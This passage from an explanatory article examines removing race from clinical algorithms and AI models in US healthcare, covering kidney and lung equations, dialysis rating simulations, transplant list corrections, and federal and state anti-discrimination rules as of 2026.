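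Clinicians may also continue to consider race after a model stops using it, which an audit of the software alone would miss. Hospitals in New York City's coalition reported that they rarely used the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, but according to DiMe, they recognised that race often influenced how clinicians counselled patients about the choice.

Evaluation costs money. The NYC Health Department reports that its coalition raised more than $3 million to help safety-net hospitals study the effects of race-based algorithms. It also set up community advisory boards to give patients a say.

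### Why a race-blind model still needs race data

A hospital can remove race from a model and still record it for audits. Without those records, nobody could calculate the group results in the example.

In July 2025 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, went further and stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one completed when patients begin treatment for kidney failure. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) describes a simulation of how this could affect dialysis centres' mortality ratings. Researchers used data from 2017 to 2020 to rate 6,895 centres with and without patients' race and ethnicity.

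Removing race and ethnicity from the calculation moved 27 percent of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients to a better rating category, and about 15 percent of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients to a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients almost disappeared, although neither care nor deaths had changed.

The simulation does not show which ratings are fairer. Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings, but a patient could choose a centre because its rating improved, even though only the formula had changed.

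### Correcting earlier decisions

Replacing a model that has wrongly denied people care helps future patients but not those already turned down. A coalition of twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area removed race from four tools, including the kidney and lung equations. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients then moved onto or up the kidney transplant list. Of these, 63 received a kidney in 2023, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Some would probably have received one anyway, and the national waiting-time policy began the same year, so the figures do not measure the effect of the coalition alone.

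A hospital can make such corrections for an AI model only if it keeps each version of the model, the inputs it received and every patient's score, including those of patients the model did not select, because they may have missed care. The hospital can then rerun old cases and ask clinicians to review those where the recommendation changes.

A changed recommendation does not prove that the original score harmed the patient, since the clinician may have ignored it. A transplant programme can backdate a patient's waiting time, but a hospital cannot reverse a delay during which a cancer became inoperable.

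### Federal and state law as of late 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination, including by race, in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying it to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI models and paper flowcharts. The eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, lists three duties for hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations:

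- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The first duty took effect in July 2024 and the other two in May 2025. They apply to the organisation that uses the tool, even if another company built it.

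The rule does not prohibit race as an input, but *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, called race "more suspect" than inputs such as age. The letter used the race-adjusted eGFR as an example. A hospital could switch to an equation without race. If it kept the old one, it had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients did not lose referrals or transplant listings because of the adjustment. The office also suggested asking vendors about inputs, auditing tools in real use, reviewing past decisions and telling patients about risky tools.

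The duties to identify and reduce risk apply only to tools that use race or another listed characteristic directly. La Cava and colleagues warn that this limit could lead hospitals to prefer tools that don't use race, even when those tools work less well. In the invented example, the accurate model would need a review because it uses race, but the refitted model, which misses 48 more cases in group A, would not. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the refitted model.

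La Cava and colleagues also criticise the government's cost estimate, which assumes that an organisation can review all its tools in one hour, even though the national task force spent ten months on the kidney equation alone.

The rule on decision tools remains in force, but enforcement looks weaker. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) confirms that the other provisions still apply. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and that the department's intentions had become less clear. The Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation (CHLPI, 2025) saw signs that enforcing health care discrimination law would not be a priority. Patients can also sue under Section 1557, though La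 Cava and colleagues are uncertain how often they will.

In July 2026, HHS removed "disparate impact" from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law at issue in the transplant lawsuits. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately harms one group without anyone intending it. HHS will still act against intentional discrimination and may treat statistical differences as evidence of intent.

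LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI. Its effect could be wider because the Section 1557 rule requires organisations to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, and some of those no longer exist. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination remains, but a hospital could now argue that it does not cover unintended racial effects.

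Keeping race in a model also carries legal risk. HHS said the old Title VI rules encouraged "race-based decision-making", and it removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach underserved groups. A hospital could face a claim of intentional discrimination if its model recommends different care for two patients solely because of their recorded race. The hospital could answer that it used race only to estimate each patient's risk and applied the same threshold to everyone. It would be harder to defend using a separate threshold for each group.

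The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that some states prohibit practices with a disparate impact, and that a growing number have laws or regulations on disparate impact from AI. State agencies or private plaintiffs can enforce these laws. A hospital may therefore face a claim under state law over a racial disparity that HHS no longer pursues under Title VI.

Hospitals also depend on vendors for information about a model. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health software to publish summaries of how they manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published in October, revises the certification programme and covers decision support, among other subjects. A hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the model's inputs and report any change to them.

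### Limits of the comparison with kidney and lung equations

The kidney and lung equations are simple and public. Anyone with a patient's creatinine, age, sex and recorded race can calculate both the old and new eGFR. An AI model may have hundreds of inputs and belong to a company that does not share it, so a hospital may be unable to refit the model or even rerun an old case. The kidney researchers could also check their equations against measured GFR, but many AI models can be checked only against recorded diagnoses.

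Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Laboratories in much of Europe had already left out the race coefficient, so switching to the 2021 kidney equation there would reduce diagnoses of kidney disease among Black patients. The effect of removing race from an AI model will likewise depend on what the hospital used before, who its patients are and how it records race.

The equations had published thresholds, such as an eGFR of 20 for transplant waiting time, but many AI scores appear as a ranked list or an alert, and each hospital decides how to use them. If a programme has room for the 500 patients with the highest scores, removing race can change who gets a place. Each patient who moves into the top 500 displaces another, so counting people who cross a published threshold would miss the effect.

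Finally, hospitals were slow to adopt the new equations. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. Five of the eight New York institutions that chose to work on lung testing were still planning the change in 2024. The delay prolonged the use of the old equations, but it also meant researchers could compare hospitals that had switched with those that had not. A software company can update an AI model for all its customers overnight, so no hospital would still be using the old version unless someone arranged that beforehand.
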